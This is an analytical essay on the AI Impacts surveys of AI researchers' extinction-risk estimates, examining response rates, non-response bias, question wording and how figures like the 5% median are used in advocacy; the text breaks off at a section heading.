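# Surveys of AI researchers' extinction-risk estimates as advocacy evidence

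## What the surveys are and which figures became famous

The Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) is a questionnaire that AI Impacts, a research project in Berkeley, California, has sent to published AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Most of the questions are about how soon machines will be able to do various kinds of work. A few are about how bad the outcome of advanced AI could be, and the answers to those are the source of two claims often repeated in the public debate about AI, that "the median researcher says 5%" and that "half of AI researchers give at least a 10% chance". Both percentages are researchers' estimates of the probability that advanced AI leads to human extinction or something comparably bad.

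Campaigners who want governments to slow or regulate AI have good reason to want a figure like this. Nobody can calculate a rate of AI catastrophes from past cases, as an insurer does for house fires, and the arguments for expecting a catastrophe are too long, technical and disputed for a legislator to settle in an hour. But a legislator can quickly grasp that people who work on the technology see a real chance of disaster in it, and may give their view extra weight because researchers have little to gain by criticising their own field. Such a figure also answers the claim that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, argues in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, a defence of the method from October 2025, that this claim would be a strong reason for public reassurance if it were true, but that the survey answers show it is false. Grace asks for less than many who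 quote the number, since the FAQ presents the forecasts as rough estimates that should prompt more careful analysis rather than action on the exact percentages.

### AI Impacts and an earlier poll

Katja Grace co-founded AI Impacts, which says it aims to answer decision-relevant questions about the future of AI. The project became well known through its 2016 survey, and by Grace's account the resulting paper was the 16th most discussed in the world in 2017. Pillay's TIME profile *Katja Grace* (2024) reported that researchers' views vary widely but that "they all agree" on the need to prioritise AI safety research. However, AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) found less agreement, with 70% of those who got the question wanting society to give safety research more priority than it had, 22% wanting about the same and 8% wanting less.

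Others had polled experts before. Müller and Bostrom, then both at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, sent a short questionnaire to four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013. They published a short version of their paper, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, in 2014 and the full version in 2016. Some people at the time feared that highly capable machines would arrive within a few decades and bring serious risks, while others ignored the subject or took it for science fiction. Müller and Bostrom wanted to know how opinion was distributed. Their respondents expected machines to go from high-level machine intelligence to superintelligence, meaning far beyond human ability, in less than 30 years.

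Müller and Bostrom had to decide which groups counted as expert. Grace's team at AI Impacts instead takes the author lists of leading AI venues and writes to every author whose address it can find, or in 2022 to a random share of them. Outsiders can check a publication record, but it is a crude test of expertise and doesn't test expertise in extinction risk.

### The four rounds

AI researchers publish mostly at conferences, so the "venues" are mainly conferences. In 2016 and 2022 AI Impacts invited authors from NeurIPS and ICML, the main machine learning conferences. In 2023 it added the conferences ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI and one journal, JMLR. This nearly quadrupled the number of respondents, but authors from the new venues answered much like authors from the old ones.

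| Round | Venues invited | Respondents | Response rate | Median for "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" | Medians for extinction or severe disempowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | NeurIPS, ICML | 352 | somewhat above the 2023 rate | 5% | not asked |
| 2022 | NeurIPS, ICML | 738 | 17% | 5% | 5%, 10% |
| 2023 | NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI, IJCAI, JMLR | 2,778 | 15% | 5% | 5%, 10%, 5% |
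| 2024 | "top AI venues" | 1,580 | not in the announcement | not in the announcement | not in the announcement |

The results of the 2024 round reached the project's site in 2026. At the end of October 2025, Grace was still describing them as coming soon. The announcement, AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, continues its title with "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought", but it contains no extinction medians and no response rate. Grace mentions in the FAQ that tens of thousands of people did not reply in 2024, which allows a rough estimate of the rate. Even if only 15,000 people did not reply, 1,580 answers would mean a response rate below 10%, a clear drop from 2023.

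In the same announcement, AI Impacts calls the 2024 round the largest survey of AI researchers conducted at the time. That cannot be right, since the announcement lists more respondents for 2023 (2,778). The phrase fits the 2023 round, which AI Impacts called "probably the biggest ever" when it came out, and someone may have carried it over. The 2023 round has since been surpassed by a University College London survey of over 4,000 researchers, which Karanam describes in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI? Our survey suggests not*.

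### Reading the numbers

The median is the middle answer when the answers are sorted from lowest to highest. If five researchers say 0%, 1%, 5%, 20% and 60%, the median is 5%. The mean, or average, is about 17% because the 60% answer raises it. If that researcher had said 95% instead, the mean would rise to about 24%, but the median would still be 5%.

When AI Impacts asked AI researchers in 2023 how likely it was that progress in AI would lead to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", the answers were lopsided, with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. A campaigner could truthfully report that the researchers gave an average chance of 16%, but the median became the famous figure, and it better describes a typical respondent.

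In 2023 AI Impacts sent 20,066 emails, of which 1,607 bounced or failed. Of the 18,459 people successfully contacted, 2,778 answered at least one question, a response rate of 15%, and 95% of those respondents reached the last page. The response rate does not show whether the 85% who did not respond hold similar views.

In its 2023 survey, AI Impacts asked about extinction or severe disempowerment using three question variants, which are different wordings given to randomly chosen groups of respondents. One group estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause such an outcome, another the probability that human inability to control future AI systems would cause it, and the third the probability that AI advances would cause it within the next 100 years. The medians were 5%, 10% and 5%, respectively. Because the variants were assigned at random, differences between the medians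 come from the wording or from chance.

AI Impacts defines high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as achieved when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Its surveys ask respondents to ignore tasks where being human is an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and to consider whether machines could do the work rather than whether people would adopt them. Pooling the 2023 answers, AI Impacts estimated a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047, compared with 2060 in the previous year's survey.

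For the question behind the famous 5% figure, respondents had to assume that HLMI will exist at some point, then divide 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Even researchers who think HLMI will never arrive had to answer as though it will. The 5% is therefore the median probability of disaster given HLMI. Anyone who doubts that HLMI will arrive would put the overall probability of disaster lower than their answer to this question. The three variants about extinction or severe disempowerment don't include this condition.

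### Where "5%" and "half" come from

The median for "extremely bad" was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023. The last of these surveys came after the release of ChatGPT and two widely signed public letters about AI risk. The mean on the same question varied more, at 9%, then 14%, then 9%. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports a lower median of 2% from a similar question put to machine learning researchers in 2019. That survey reworded the question and changed the definition of HLMI, so the wording may explain part of the gap.

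The often-repeated claim about half of researchers comes from AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, which reported that 48% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome. The median answer was 5%. A quarter of respondents put the chance at exactly 0%, and about 27% gave answers between 0% and 10%. The middle respondent was near the top of this group, so if two or three more people in every hundred had answered 10% instead of 5%, the median would have been 10%.

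The claim that "the median researcher says 5%" is misleading if readers take it to mean that most researchers' estimates are near 5%. A large group sees no risk at all, and a larger group puts the risk at 10% or more.

Since then, "half" has become harder to defend. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, which covers the 2022 and 2023 rounds together, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report that between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction, depending on the wording. The 51% must come from the question about losing control of AI, the only one with a median as high as 10%. For another wording, "about two in five" would be accurate. It is safer to say that half of respondents gave a probability of 5% or more, as Scientific American did in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, a critical report on the 2023 round. On the "extremely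 bad" question, the share was 57.8%.

The same questionnaires produced other results that are seldom quoted alongside the extinction figures. In 2023, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes from HLMI more likely than bad ones, though 48% of them still gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. The mean probability was 23% for "extremely good" outcomes and 9% for "extremely bad" ones. The answers about pace are more awkward for anyone campaigning for a slowdown. When AI Impacts asked 675 respondents which rate of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic for humanity's future, 35% chose a slower rate, 27% the current one and 38% a faster one. Concern about nearer dangers was also far more widespread than concern about extinction. For instance, 86% thought the spread of false information, such as through deepfakes, deserved substantial or extreme concern.

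The extinction medians therefore come from people who on balance expected AI to turn out well and who, as a group, did not want it slowed. That doesn't refute the 5% figure. Campaigners can cite it in their favour, since a warning carries more weight from an optimist than from a pessimist, but they can't fairly present the respondents as supporters of their programme.

### Money and publication

Much of the surveys' cost is payments to respondents. In 2023 AI Impacts offered each of them $50, and Grace mentions paying about $100,000 to some 2,000 people. The FTX Future Fund, the philanthropic fund of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, encouraged the 2022 round and meant to finance it, but FTX went bankrupt before the fund paid. AI Impacts does not name a funder on its web pages for the 2022 and 2023 rounds, and Grace discusses funders at some length in the FAQ without naming one.

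Grace answers the suspicion of bias by saying that money for this kind of work has been easy to find, so there is little reason to flatter funders, and that it would be strange to spend $100,000 on reducing bias only to put it back for a donor's sake. This is a fair reply to the charge of cooking the results, but it does not address a milder worry, that money is easy to find because funders already think extinction is an important subject. Such funders could affect which questions researchers hear without interfering with any of the answers. The Scientific American report dwells on effective altruism, a movement that aims to do the most good possible with its resources and has come to rank AI with nuclear weapons among the threats to humanity. The 2023 survey's acknowledgements show some overlap. Among many others, AI Impacts thanks Will MacAskill, a founder of the movement, as well as Max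 Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute and Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, whose organisations were behind the public letters of 2023. The thanks are for help with the research, and asking informed people to comment on a draft is ordinary practice, but some of the people who helped had a stake in how the public would take the survey.

The 2016 results appeared in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in 2018 as *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* AI Impacts posted the 2022 results on its own wiki on 4 August of that year, a day after the survey closed. They had not yet appeared in a journal when columnists took them up. AI Impacts lists ten notable citations of that round, five of them in the *New York Times*. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) released the 2023 results as a preprint in January 2024, and the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* published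 the 2022 and 2023 results together in October 2025.

Grace points out that the questions and methods had hardly changed since 2016, so referees had in effect already approved them. That is a reasonable point about the method, but referees who accept a survey of opinion do not vouch for the opinions. Grace and colleagues write in the journal version that experts' predictions "should not be seen as a reliable guide to objective truth".

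## Who was invited and who answered

About 85% of the researchers who could have answered AI Impacts' 2023 survey did not. If they would have answered differently from those who did, the results are off by an amount that nobody can work out from the answers alone. Statisticians call this error non-response bias. The 5% median may describe AI researchers in general or only those willing to fill in a questionnaire about the future of AI, depending on why the others did not respond.

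### From author lists to 2,778 replies

Grace and colleagues started with everyone who had published at the six venues in 2022, about 21,800 people. They found email addresses for 92% of them in the papers, other AI publications and elsewhere. They received 2,778 replies, from 15% of the people the emails reached and about 13% of the original list.

AI Impacts invited people from a list of authors instead of handpicking them, which is a large advantage over most polls of "experts". Each invitation also carried a private link, so enthusiasts could not pass the survey around. But Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, complained to Scientific American that AI Impacts had left out FAccT and AIES, the leading conferences on AI ethics. Researchers who publish there may well think differently about extinction from those who build models. The four venues that AI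 Impacts added in 2023 made little difference to the answers, but they cover much the same technical work as the first two, so this is weak evidence about the ethicists. The median respondent had worked in their area of AI for only five years.

AI Impacts then put the addresses in random order and ran a small experiment. It offered the first 1,003 people $50 to answer the survey, which took a median of about 16 minutes, and offered the next 1,003 nothing. The group offered money replied at a substantially higher rate, so AI Impacts extended the offer to everyone, including the second group. Depending on their country, respondents could take the money as a gift card, a prepaid card or a donation to charity.

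Most people received their invitation on 15 October 2023, a few days after an email announcing it. Four reminders followed before the survey closed on 24 October.

The payment was meant to reduce bias as well as increase responses, since someone who answers for $50 may not care about the subject. In a comment under *How bad a future do ML researchers expect*, Grace wrote that paying people in 2022 had probably not changed the response rate much. The 2023 experiment is better evidence of the payment's effect because it assigned the offer at random.

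AI Impacts also kept the invitation vague. It gave the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk or extinction. However, the emails linked to earlier rounds of the survey and named some of the team and their institutions. Grace and colleagues concede that a recipient who followed the links or remembered the press coverage could have guessed that the survey would ask about risk, and that this grows more likely with every round.

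### Skipping a question and skipping the survey

In the 2023 survey, only about a quarter of the respondents answered the question about extinction within 100 years, because the survey software showed each respondent one of three question variants, chosen at random. Readers sometimes wrongly conclude that the rest refused to answer. The general question received 1,321 answers, the one about losing control of AI 661, and the one with the 100-year limit 655. The total was 2,637 answers, or 95% of everyone who took part.

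Separately, 2,704 people, or 97% of respondents, answered the question about the long-run outcomes of HLMI that produced the famous 5% figure, so almost every respondent gave a probability for a catastrophe twice. Each respondent saw a variant chosen at random, so the 655 people are a fair sample of all respondents, and a share based on their answers has a margin of error of about four percentage points.

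The 97% answer rate is partly due to the survey software, which let respondents skip every question except the one about long-run outcomes. People with no opinion on it had to enter five numbers or leave the survey, and few left. The other ordinary questions had an average answer rate of 96% among the people who saw them, and the lowest rate was 90%.

AI Impacts calculated the most that skipping could have raised the 2023 median for the second extinction question. It assumed that the 5% of respondents who didn't finish the survey were the least worried about AI, and that the least worried 5% of those who remained skipped the question. The true median would then be the answer now at the 45th percentile, meaning the answer with 45% of responses below it. That answer is 5%, the same as the reported median, so skipping could not have raised the 2023 median.

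Only 536 of the 738 respondents to the 2022 survey, or 73%, finished it, a lower rate than in 2023, and 559 answered the question about long-run outcomes. The claim that "half of AI researchers" see at least a 10% chance of disaster comes from those 559 people, 48% of whom gave that answer. If the other 179 had all put the chance below 10%, the share would have been 36%. That is an extreme assumption, and nobody has shown that the people who quit were unworried. Still, campaigners who quote "half" are quoting the 2022 survey, while AI Impacts uses the 2023 figures to defend its completion rate. The direct extinction questions in 2022 got only 149 and 162 answers, so the complaint that few people answered them was fair for that year.

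In 2023, 15,681 of the people invited answered nothing. Of these, 492 opened the survey and left. They were 15% of everyone who opened it, which is unrelated to the survey's response rate, also 15%. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined. But AI Impacts points out that visitors could see only the first three pages before they had to answer something, and that extinction first came up on the third.

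If all of these 492 had put the chance of an extremely bad outcome below 5%, the share of people giving 5% or more would have fallen from 57.8% to about 49%, and the median would have slipped just under 5%. That is a harsh assumption, since nobody knows why most of them left, but it shows how close the well-known 5% median is to falling. The other 15,189 researchers who didn't respond never opened the survey, so the wording of the questions can't have kept them away.

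### The objection on the Effective Altruism Forum

When the 2023 results came out, Grace (2024) summarised them in *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's discussion site. The first comment came from lilly, a member of the movement who had cited the earlier surveys. The comment argued that many AI researchers aren't much concerned about the risks, so they may not have opened a survey like this one, and would have answered differently if they had. For that reason, lilly was not inclined to change any beliefs about what researchers in general think.

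lilly added that medical journals guard against this problem with minimum response rates. By lilly's account JAMA asks for more than 60% and the BMJ for more than 65%, and 15% is a long way below either. People who reply are probably younger, earn less and are likelier to work in universities, and they may know the earlier surveys.

Grace and colleagues defend the 15% response rate by citing a 2003 analysis by Hamilton, which found a median rate of 26% across 199 surveys. Rates were lower for larger mailing lists, with about 10% expected for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people. By that standard, AI Impacts' rate was fairly good. lilly objects that 26% is still much higher than 15%, and that few of those surveys are likely to have paid respondents as much.

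Both sides are arguing about the response rate, which matters less than it seems to. A survey with a 60% response rate can be badly wrong if the other 40% all share a view, and a survey with a 15% rate can be right if people didn't respond for reasons unrelated to their views, such as a full inbox. In a 2026 update to Effortmark's *Survey response rates*, a specialist who wrote a book on surveys explains that the absolute rate once seemed important, but that it matters more whether the people who respond are representative. According to the same page, response rates have fallen steadily since the 1950s, when a well-designed survey could often get over 90%. If the decline has continued, Hamilton's 26% is too high a benchmark for 2023. Even so, the comparison shows only that AI Impacts got an ordinary number of replies for a mailing of that size, which doesn't rule out bias.

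Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, asked lilly how large the bias would have to be to matter. If 40% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or something similar, and researchers concerned about risk were three times as likely to answer, the true share would be about 20%. Christiano called this a significant revision, though probably no bigger than other errors in the survey, and thought a threefold difference implausibly large for a survey whose invitation mentioned only progress in AI. Even a twofold difference would surprise Christiano, who said it would imply a serious "piranha problem", the statisticians' term for the observation that one behaviour cannot have many large and independent causes. If views on AI risk alone doubled a person's chance of answering an email, many other traits ought to matter as much, and they could not all have such large, independent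 effects.

Christiano guessed a ratio of up to about 1.5 in either direction, because the largest differences between demographic groups were that size. The true share would then be between 30% and 50%.

lilly replied that the vague invitation was a good idea but could not rule the problem out, and explained where the suspicion came from. Two friends who were professors of computer science had the impression that their colleagues worried less than the survey suggested. Grace had already asked why such an impression should be less biased than a survey, and it is a fair question. Conversations with friends have no response rate at all. Christiano's impressions of academic opinion, moreover, agreed with the survey. But lilly was right to complain that the response rate appeared so late in the preprint (on page 20, as lilly recalled), when it is standard practice in lilly's field to give it at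 the start.

### The arithmetic of the missing answers

We can learn very little from the survey without assuming something about the 85% who did not respond. If 40% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of extinction, they make up 6% of everyone contacted (40% of 15%). The true share is 6% if no nonrespondents agree with them and 91% (6% plus 85%) if all of them do. A larger survey with the same response rate would not narrow this range, so the growth from 738 to 2,778 respondents does not answer lilly.

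To get further, one has to assume something about how the two groups differ. Call a researcher "concerned" if they give at least a 10% chance, and let *p* be the true share of concerned researchers. Suppose a fraction *q* of the unconcerned reply, and that concerned researchers reply *r* times as often, so that *rq* of them do. Among the people who reply, the share who are concerned is then

*s* = *prq* / (*prq* + (1 − *p*)*q*) = *pr* / (*pr* + 1 − *p*).

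The survey gives *s*, and we want *p*. Solving for it gives

*p* = *s* / (*s* + *r*(1 − *s*)).

With *s* at 40% and an overall response rate of 15%, the formula leads to these results:

| *r* | Concerned researchers who reply | Other researchers who reply | True share who are concerned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 15% | 40% |
| 1.5 | 20% | 13% | 31% |
| 2 | 24% | 12% | 25% |
| 3 | 33% | 11% | 18% |

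Even in the last row, nearly one researcher in five gives at least a 10% chance of a catastrophe. An advocate who only wants to show that concern reaches well beyond a few eccentrics can therefore accept lilly's suspicion in full and still make the point. The suspicion does undermine the claim that half of researchers give such a chance. The highest share from 2023 was the 51% who gave at least 10% when asked about losing control of AI, and a ratio of 1.5 reduces it to 41%.

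The 5% median is more sensitive to who responded than the discussion on the forum suggests. In 2023, 57.8% of respondents gave a probability of 5% or more to an extremely bad outcome. If people who would give such answers were more than about 1.37 times as likely to respond as everyone else (*r* > 1.37), the median among all invited researchers would be below 5%. Response rates of 17.5% and 12.5% would put it just below 5%, and Christiano's modest ratio of 1.5 would also put it below 5%.

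Someone who would answer 5% has no obvious reason to be keener to fill in the survey than someone who would answer 2%, so the possibility of response bias does not make the 5% probably wrong. If opinion affects who replies, it should do so mostly at the extremes, among people who have made AI risk their cause and people who find the whole subject ridiculous or harmful. Most of the evidence AI Impacts offers is about one or the other of these groups.

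### Evidence on who stayed away

Respondents and non-respondents are easiest to compare on publicly visible traits. Grace's team compared the two groups' demographics in 2016 and found little difference. In 2022 a member of the AI Impacts team, replying to a comment under *2022 AI expert survey results*, thought there were no data on selection bias and couldn't think of a good way to measure it. A reader suggested looking up the demographics of people who had not replied. Grace's team made a more thorough comparison in 2023, drawing random samples of 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents and using public information to make its best guess at each person's gender, region, seniority and employer.

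People in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women were 66% as common. Authors with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to reply as the average person on the list, and people in Asia were 84% as likely. The low reply rate among highly cited authors fits Mitchell's suspicion that such surveys attract junior people. Mitchell, who generally ignores strangers' requests for extra work, had ignored the invitation to this survey.

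A difference in reply rates distorts the result only if the groups also hold different opinions, and here they mostly don't. Respondents from industry and academia had the same median of 5% on the extinction questions. Women expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad, but there are few of them in the field. If women made up 10% of the non-respondents and 6.6% of the respondents, and the share of women who were concerned were 20 points lower than the share of men, the mismatch would change the overall share by less than one point. The difference for Asia goes against lilly's suspicion. Respondents who took their first degree there gave a median of 10%, against 5% for those from Europe and North America, so including more of them would make the results show slightly more concern.

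The results depend on how seniority is measured. Of the respondents with over 1,000 citations, 59.0% gave at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome, about the same as everyone else. But the share was lower among people with more experience, at 54.4% for those with at least five years in their field, 51.4% for at least ten and 48.0% for at least twenty. The effect of seniority is small, as AI Impacts says, but the median estimate in the group with at least twenty years was below 5%.

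One could correct for such differences by weighting, which means counting the answers of under-represented groups more heavily. Joshua Blake, a commenter on the forum, wanted to see this done but expected it to change little. When Pew Research Center (2025) surveyed 1,013 AI experts in the United States, it left the answers unweighted because there is no definitive source on the makeup of the AI expert population, and it told readers not to take the results as representative of any experts but those who responded. AI Impacts was better placed to try weighting, since it had a fixed list and a sample of the people who had not replied. But weighting can't correct for differences within a group. Two male doctoral students in Germany with thirty citations each look identical in public records, so comparing demographics won't reveal that the one who worries about AI answered the survey and the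 other didn't.

The best evidence on whether people who work on AI risk were more likely to answer is what respondents reported about themselves. AI Impacts asked how much thought they had given to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, and only 10.3% chose the top answer, "a great deal", which the survey described as a particular interest. Grace acknowledges that people who work professionally on catastrophic AI risk are probably more likely to take part, since some have written in to make sure their colleagues were invited. But nearly all of them should be in that 10.3%. If the whole group were removed, and all of them had given at least a 10% chance, the share of respondents giving at least 10% would fall from 40% to 33%. If they had all given at least 5%, the share giving at least 5% would fall from 57.8% to 53%, and the median would not change.

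A second AI Impacts result supports the same conclusion. Among respondents who had thought about the subject "a little" or "very little", the median for extinction or severe disempowerment was 5%, the same as for all respondents. Among those who had thought about it "a lot" or "a great deal", it was 9%. People who have thought little about a topic are unlikely to spend fifteen minutes on a survey to make a point about it, so this is strong evidence that AI safety enthusiasts did not produce the widely cited 5% figure.

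It is much weaker evidence about the people who dismiss the risk. Researchers who think that talk of superhuman machines is nonsense may have thought about it a great deal or hardly at all, and if they throw away any email about "the future of AI progress", the survey misses both kinds. The vague invitation doesn't prevent this, because it leaves out the word "extinction" but still announces a survey of predictions, and people who find such predictions worthless have a reason to ignore it.

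The organisers' names might also have tipped recipients off. In 2022 Grace sent out small batches of invitations under different names and logos, including those of Oxford, AI Impacts and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an organisation known for its warnings about AI. Each logo drew 8–9% of recipients before reminders. Response rates varied more with the stated affiliation, but in no sensible pattern. Oxford alone did especially well, while Oxford together with its own Future of Humanity Institute did especially badly. Grace warns that this was not a careful experiment, because other parts of the email changed at the same time. Still, the results make it unlikely that recognising the organisers had a large effect. So does the first round in 2016, when AI Impacts was almost unknown and the median probability given to an extremely bad outcome was already 5%.

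There is very little direct evidence about people who refuse on principle. In the 2024 round, AI Impacts added a link where people could quickly explain why they did not want to take part. Of the tens of thousands of non-respondents, 12 used it. Two of them gave, among other reasons, a fear of what this kind of research might lead to, such as support for slowing AI down or less attention to present-day problems. Grace puts the share of non-respondents with such reasons at something like 10% and thinks even that unlikely. With only 12 answers, the share could as easily be 3% or 40%, and people who explain a refusal are an unrepresentative sample. Some critics do take part, including Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, who told Scientific American that he had answered the 2023 survey and later regretted it.

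Still, suppose that a tenth of the nonrespondents stayed away because they disapprove of the survey, that all of them would have given a low probability, and that the other nonrespondents are like the respondents. The concerned share then falls from 40% to about 37%. The share giving 5% or more falls to 53%, so the median is again at least 5%. The median drops below 5% only when we add the earlier assumption and also exclude everyone with a particular interest in the subject. The concerned share is then about 30%, and the share giving 5% or more is 48%.

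The formula gives thirty percent for a ratio of about 1.5, the same as Christiano's guess. That seems a reasonable upper limit on the evidence we have, and reaching it took two pessimistic assumptions at once. A ratio of 3 would require a much larger group of silent sceptics, which no one has found, though no one has looked much.

lilly proposed one way to look. AI Impacts could write to a random 4,000 researchers and offer each of them more, say $100. Even if 30% replied, this would cost $120,000, less than the roughly $139,000 that 2,778 payments of $50 come to. Grace answered that AI Impacts had tried $100 the year before and that "if anything it lowered the response rate", which lilly found hard to believe. Yet Grace later listed the same idea among the things AI Impacts could still do, namely to pay some respondents much more than $50 and estimate the effect. The value of such a trial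 doesn't depend on getting everyone to reply. If a larger payment brings in people who would otherwise have stayed silent, and their answers look like everybody else's, the case for a large bias becomes much harder to make. If their answers are lower, the difference would give the first real estimate of *r*.

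## What the extinction questions asked

Even if the 2,778 people who answered in 2023 resemble the researchers who didn't, what the 5% figure refers to depends on which of four questions they were answering. The survey asked each respondent about the long-run outcomes of HLMI and, near the end, one of three variants of a question about extinction or severe disempowerment.

### The four wordings

Grace and colleagues began the outcomes question with an instruction: "Assume for the purpose of this question that HLMI will at some point exist." Respondents then divided 100% among five outcomes: "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)", "on balance bad", "more or less neutral", "on balance good" and "extremely good (e.g. rapid growth in human flourishing)".

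The other three questions each asked for a single number. They all start with "What probability do you put on" and name the same outcome, "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". In the general version, the cause is "future AI advances". In the second, it is "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". The third is the general version with "within the next 100 years" added at the end.

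| Question | Respondents | Mean | Median | Share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcomes of HLMI, share for "extremely bad" | 2,704 | 9% | 5% | 38% |
| Future AI advances, no time limit | 1,321 | 16.2% | 5% | 47% |
| Inability to control AI, no time limit | 661 | 19.4% | 10% | 51% |
| Future AI advances, next 100 years | 655 | 14.4% | 5% | 41% |

At least a quarter of the researchers who got the general version of the question answered 19% or more, and at least a quarter of those asked about losing control of AI answered 29% or more.

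### A part likelier than the whole

The general question covers extinction or severe disempowerment caused by AI advances in any way, such as a terrorist group designing a virus with an AI system it controls. The loss-of-control question covers only cases where humans lose control of AI, so its probability can't be higher. Yet estimates for the loss-of-control question had a higher median, 10% against 5%, and a higher mean. The same thing happened in 2022, when the medians were also 10% and 5% and the means were 20.5% and 15.7%.

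Each respondent saw only one variant, so none of them necessarily contradicted themselves. A researcher who gave a 10% chance of extinction from losing control of AI might well have given 10% or more on the general question. But AI Impacts assigned the variants at random, so the gap between the two sets of answers must come from chance or from the wording.

In groups of this size, chance alone can easily produce a four-point difference in the share giving at least 10%. But it is a poor explanation for the 3.2-point difference between the means, since chance should produce a difference above about 2.3 points only one time in twenty, and the 2022 answers differ in the same direction. The effect of the wording is probably larger than 3.2 points, because the general question should have had the higher mean if researchers see any danger in AI that stays under control.

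The median doubled from 5% in the general version to 10% in the version that mentions control, which makes the effect look bigger than it is. People answer questions like these in round numbers. In the general version, 47% of respondents gave 10% or more, so no more than about 3% can have given an answer between 5% and 10%. When the answers are ranked, they jump from 5% to 10% very close to the middle. The middle respondent was just below the jump in one group and just above it in the other. The doubling reflects a difference of about four respondents in every hundred, so it doesn't show that researchers in general think the danger is twice as great when the question mentions control.

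The narrower question may have drawn higher answers because of a mistake similar to the conjunction fallacy, in which people rate a detailed story as more probable than the broader event that includes it. The phrase "human inability to control" AI gave respondents the start of a story, whereas people who got the general version had to think of a route to catastrophe for themselves. Alternatively, some respondents may have taken the loss of control as given and estimated how likely extinction would be in that case, which would make a higher answer reasonable. The numbers alone aren't enough to tell which of these happened.

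Answers to the 100-year variant were more consistent with its wording. It is narrower than the general question, and it drew a lower mean and a lower share of answers at or above 10%. But excluding catastrophes after 2123 lowered the mean by only about a ninth. Researchers who expect HLMI around the middle of this century may well think that a disaster would follow soon after it or not at all, or they may have paid little attention to the time limit.

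Grace argues in AI Impacts' FAQ that the variants support each other. If the chance is 5% within a hundred years, it must be at least 5% for all time, so the median view puts the general risk at 5% or more. The logic is sound, but when applied to the loss-of-control question, it implies that the median for the general risk must be at least 10%, while the people who were asked about the general risk gave 5%. Either their answers were too low or the loss-of-control answers were too high, and the survey doesn't show which. The medians don't support an estimate much more exact than 5% to 10%, depending on the question.

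The gap between the outcomes question and the three variants is larger, and the same people answered both. They gave "extremely bad" outcomes of HLMI a mean probability of 9%, but later in the same sitting they gave extinction or severe disempowerment a mean of about 16.5% across the three variants. One would expect the second figure to be lower, because the outcomes question assumes that HLMI will exist and the variants do not. Suppose a researcher thinks HLMI has an 80% chance of ever existing, that it would then have a 10% chance of causing disaster, and that nothing short of HLMI could cause one. That researcher should answer 10% to the first question and 8% to the general variant.

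Random assignment makes it possible to see effects like these, which are hard to isolate without it. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports how the audience at a Harvard University event answered an adapted form of the general question. Before the event, the median answer fell in the 40% to 60% band and the mean was 50.5%. The study lists several likely reasons for this result: the audience chose to come, it was a different population, people picked a band instead of writing a number, the question now included the word "unimpeded" in brackets, and AI had advanced for more than two years since 2023. With so many changes at once, it isn't possible to tell how much the wording contributed.

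### What the combined outcome hides

A researcher can answer 5% to any of the three variants without thinking that AI might kill everyone, because the outcome also includes a future in which people survive but permanently lose all control over their affairs. Grace explains in AI Impacts' FAQ that the team was interested in anything that would effectively end humanity, not only in cases where everyone dies.

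The combined risk of extinction and disempowerment is a reasonable thing to ask about, but, as Grace admits, nobody knows how much of the 5% is literal extinction. Grace concedes there is some evidence that the fraction is low, because some respondents wrote in risks other than extinction when they had the chance, and because AI researchers, in Grace's experience, commonly worry more about other things. The median for extinction would be 1% if every respondent had assigned a fifth of their estimate to extinction and the rest to disempowerment, and 5% if they had all meant only extinction. The survey is consistent with both figures, and with ones below 1%.

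The word "extremely" in the outcomes question covers even more. Extinction appears there only as an example, after "e.g.", so a respondent could fairly count a permanent worldwide dictatorship or a war that killed a billion people. Grace and colleagues point out that the answers to this question were close to the answers about extinction or severe disempowerment, which might suggest that respondents mostly had those outcomes in mind. This is weak support, because the medians are close but the means are not. The comparison also can't separate extinction from disempowerment, because both questions combine them.

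The difference between the means may arise because the second question combined extinction with severe disempowerment. Someone who thinks of severe disempowerment as a gentle decline, with machines running things competently and people living in comfort, could have put it under "on balance bad" in the first question but would have had to include it in the second. The rise from 9% to 16.5% would then involve no contradiction. It would mean that a good part of what researchers expect is a loss of power that they don't regard as the worst possible outcome.

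AI Impacts randomly varied the cause and the time limit in its questions, but in 2022 and 2023 every variant asked about the same combined outcome, "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species." Asking a few hundred respondents about extinction alone would have given a direct estimate of how much of the combined probability was for extinction.

Extinction and a permanent loss of human control over the future suggest different causes and remedies, as Grace notes, and a headline that mentions only extinction misstates what the researchers were asked. For some purposes the distinction matters little, since a legislator who hears that half the respondents see at least a 5% chance of humanity permanently losing control of its future has reason to be alarmed whether or not anyone dies.

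### Five boxes to fill

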